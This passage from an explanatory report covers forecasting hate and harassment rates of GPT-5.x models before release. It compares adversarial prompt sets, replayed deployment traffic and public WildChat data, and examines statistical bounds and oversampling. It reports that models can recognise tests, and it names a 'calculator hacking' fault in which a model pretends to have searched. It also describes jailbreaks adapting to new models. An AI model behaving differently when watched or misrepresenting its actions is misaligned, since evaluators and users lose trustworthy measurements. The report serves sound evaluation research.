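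In the table, each pair of figures gives the rate for the older model and then for the newer one.

| Category and change of model | Challenging Prompts, share failed | Deployment simulation, per 100,000 replies | Production, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.7% → 15.9% | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.4 → 38.0 |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 | 38.0 → 17.8 |
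| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Harassment, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 24.1% → 29.4% | 27.5 → 38.6 | 32.0 → 70.4 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 29.4% → 19.0% | 34.2 → 29.2 | 70.4 → 56.0 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 19.0% → 21.0% | 37.6 → 36.5 | 56.0 → 63.4 |

Deployment simulation was no better than Challenging Prompts at predicting the direction of these changes. Both methods correctly predicted the four large changes. Challenging Prompts also correctly predicted both of the smaller changes in harassment, while simulation predicted only one. This is modest evidence that a test on adversarially selected prompts can show whether a new model will be more or less abusive than the last.

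Such a test is a very poor guide to how much abuse users will see. GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times its production rate. No fixed conversion factor would turn test rates into production rates, because the ratio differs between models. For hate, the test rate was about 1,000 times the production rate for GPT-5 but only about 120 times for GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible conversion. For each category, they fitted the formula

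$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta$$

where *x* is the failure rate on Challenging Prompts and *q* is the production rate. They used three earlier models to estimate *α* and *β*, which leaves very little data to reveal a bad fit. The next table compares the resulting forecasts for GPT-5.4 with those from simulation and with the assumption that nothing would change.

| Replies per 100,000 | Harassment | Hate |
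|---|---|---|
| Converted from Challenging Prompts | 47.6 | 18.6 |
| Deployment simulation | 36.5 | 25.1 |
| Same rate as GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 17.9 |
| **Measured after release** | **63.4** | **39.0** |

Simulation came closest for hate but was the worst of the three for harassment. All the forecasts were too low.

The harassment forecasts were too low for all three new models, by factors of 1.7 to 1.9. The simulated rates for the older models were also too low, so part of the error probably comes from the simulation. Multiplying the older model's production rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the older model's could cancel that part. For GPT-5.4 this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5 was. The same correction improves the other two harassment forecasts but makes one of the hate forecasts slightly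 worse.

### Where the forecasts failed

The researchers' main hypothesis was that deployment simulation would forecast rates better than assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of cases. The results did not support the hypothesis. Simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

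Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so it was hard to predict them more accurately than by assuming no change. Simulation had a smaller error than this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Among the content categories, simulation improved on the no-change assumption most for hate and did worst against it for harassment.

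Simulation's lead over the converted Challenging Prompts rates is also uncertain. Simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories, with a final p-value of 0.047. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release and 0.006 for the revised ones. The researchers then corrected errors in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the final result as confirming their hypothesis.

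The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An underestimate of that size in a toxicity forecast could make an unacceptable model look safe.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any systematic difference from its production rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the problem arose because they generated replies with different software from the live service. They have since changed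 the software they use.

Tools are harder to reproduce, because a new model may run a search that the old one didn't run or edit a file that it didn't edit. The team has another language model invent the tool's response. In a test on coding tasks, this simulator had access to the original transcript, the code and past tool responses. A model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. Ordinary abusive text depends much less on tools, so this problem matters most for agents that send or post messages.

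#### Missing traffic

The study left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, and employees' conversations. It also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI's programming interface (API). The remaining conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

These exclusions could matter more for abuse than for most other faults. Someone planning to generate threats might prefer a Temporary Chat or refuse to share data. API customers can write their own system prompts, and in the persona tests, system prompts greatly raised the toxic rates of some models. The 0.10% figure for GPT-5.4 describes one part of ChatGPT's traffic, and the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

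#### Forecasts from different versions of the simulation

OpenAI's published harassment forecasts for three successive models do not form a trend. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected fewer in actual use because of its other safeguards. The later study measured more violations than the card predicted, and its revised simulation gave a less accurate forecast than the original.

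OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast about 56 violations per 100,000 conversation turns and acknowledged that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The apparent sixfold improvement probably comes mostly from a change in measurement. OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same new version of the method. It had changed the simulation too much to fairly check the earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against production data.

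### Can models tell a test from real use?

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would with a real user. The measured value of *t<sub>s</sub>* would then be too low, and even knowing the traffic exactly would not correct it.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The simulated conversations evidently contain few of the clues that identify other tests.

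The conventional tests in this comparison included maths questions, programming tasks, and tests for deception and cheating, but none measured toxic language. The classifier relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. A long list of templated requests for insults might be as easy to recognise, but a test built from real prompts, such as Challenging Prompts, might not be.

A model that can identify a test when asked may also not think about being tested unprompted. In the tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures are a better reason for concern than the near-perfect classification, but they do not show how much recognizing a test would change the rate of toxic outputs.

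### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

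In a longer analysis with five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That is precise enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in harassment. Forecasts were much worse for faults connected with tools and long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat.

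Outsiders can test for toxic output more easily than for faults such as concealing uncertainty, because the judge didn't need the model's private reasoning to identify hate or harassment. For the other faults, it also read that reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies that showed misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated safety audits, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement).

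This agreement is encouraging for simulated tests, since Petri's conversations are entirely artificial. But both scores cover many kinds of fault, and common ones such as inventing facts may determine most of the ranking, so the agreement doesn't show that Petri would rank the models correctly on abuse alone. The judge was also an OpenAI model rating OpenAI's models among others, although replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

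### Attackers who adapt to the new model

The user's messages in a replayed conversation were written in response to the old model. If the new model refuses a request that the old one would have answered, a real user might rephrase it, but the replay stops after one reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. But they looked at average traffic, and persistent attackers have little influence on that average.

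Attackers can also adapt between conversations. A jailbreak that worked on the old model may fail on its successor until someone posts a modified version online. The replay contains only the original attack, so it can make the new model look safer than it will be a few months later.

The earlier multi-turn tests on GPT-6 Astra give some idea of how large this effect could be. The best attacker not trained against the model succeeded 6.3% of the time, and the best one trained against it succeeded 38.4% of the time. Those tests used mixed harmful requests. If the same rates applied to skilled attacks in the invented traffic above, a replay of old attacks would forecast a deployed toxic rate of about 0.022%, but the actual rate would be about 0.038% once the attackers had adapted.

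The GPT-5.4 study could not have detected slow adaptation, because it measured production traffic only from the 7th to the 21st day after release. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to system prompts may have caused some of that variation. A forecast that is accurate for the first month may therefore be poor for the first year.

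Developers still need adversarial tests to estimate what attackers who adapt can do. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and reported how its resistance depended on the number of attempts. Developers can use such a test to estimate *t<sub>s</sub>* for skilled attacks, but they also have to estimate how many users will make those attacks.

### When a test finds no toxic outputs

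Suppose a tester replays *n* conversations and finds no toxic output. If each reply has an independent chance *p* of being toxic, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no toxic outputs in *n* conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 conversations, that limit is 0.3%, far above any hate or harassment rate in OpenAI's production data. For 100,000 conversations, it is 0.003%, the figure that Sheahan and Carroll give for their WildChat sample.

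Measuring very rare failures requires very large samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing even one case, and ruling out a rate that high would take about 30 million conversations without a failure. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

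The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the judge catches every toxic output. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The limit applies only to the kind of traffic in the sample. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 61% chance of containing no skilled attacks. If it contains none, a clean result provides no information about how the model responds to them.

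### Oversampling hostile conversations

A tester can get more information about rare attacks by deliberately including too many of them and correcting for it afterwards. Williams and colleagues propose this for future versions of deployment simulation but have not tested it. The correction gives each reply a weight equal to its group's share of real traffic divided by its share of the sample, *v<sub>s</sub>*:

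$$\hat r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_{s(i)}}{v_{s(i)}}\,y_i$$

Here *s*(*i*) is the group that message *i* belongs to, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the reply is toxic and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the tester replays 10,000 messages from the invented traffic, but chooses 9,000 from ordinary use, 600 simple attacks and 400 skilled ones.

| Kind of message | Messages in sample | Expected toxic replies | Weight | Weighted count |
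|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 9,000 | 0.9 | 1.106 | 0.995 |
| Simple attacks | 600 | 12 | 0.075 | 0.9 |
| Skilled attacks | 400 | 160 | 0.0125 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 172.9 | | 3.895 |

The expected toxic rate with weights is 3.895 in 10,000, or 0.039%, which is correct. The unweighted test would give 1.7%, about 44 times that rate.

Oversampling also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error is about 0.011 percentage points, compared with about 0.020 for a random sample of 10,000 messages. A random sample would need around 33,000 messages to do as well. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from ordinary use, where the tester expects only about one toxic reply in 9,000. Testing additional hostile messages can't reduce that part of the uncertainty.

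Taking too few ordinary messages can make the estimate worse. If the sample had only 1,000 of them, one toxic reply in that group would add about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, more than twice the deployed rate. The estimate would usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

#### When the weights fail

The weights are most reliable when every group comes from the same set of real conversations. A developer could run a classifier over all the logs, count the messages it marks as hostile, and sample at random from both the marked and unmarked messages. Even a poor classifier would not bias the result, because the hostile messages it missed could still be sampled from the unmarked group, and the developer would know each group's exact share of the logs.

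This no longer holds if the attacks come from a red-teaming collection and the tester guesses their share of real traffic. If skilled attacks made up 0.2% of messages instead of 0.05%, the deployed rate in the example would be about 0.099%, not 0.039%. Collecting more replies would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

The attacks within each group may also be unrepresentative. If real users carried out the skilled strategies less competently than the red team and succeeded 10% of the time instead of 40%, the deployed rate would be about 0.024%. Weighting can't correct for this because it adjusts only how often each group appears, not how realistic its prompts are.

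Finally, no weight can correct for a strategy missing from the sample. Suppose a jailbreak invented after the test grows to 0.1% of traffic and draws toxic replies 40% of the time. It would double the deployed rate to about 0.08%, but the tester's estimate would stay at 0.039%.
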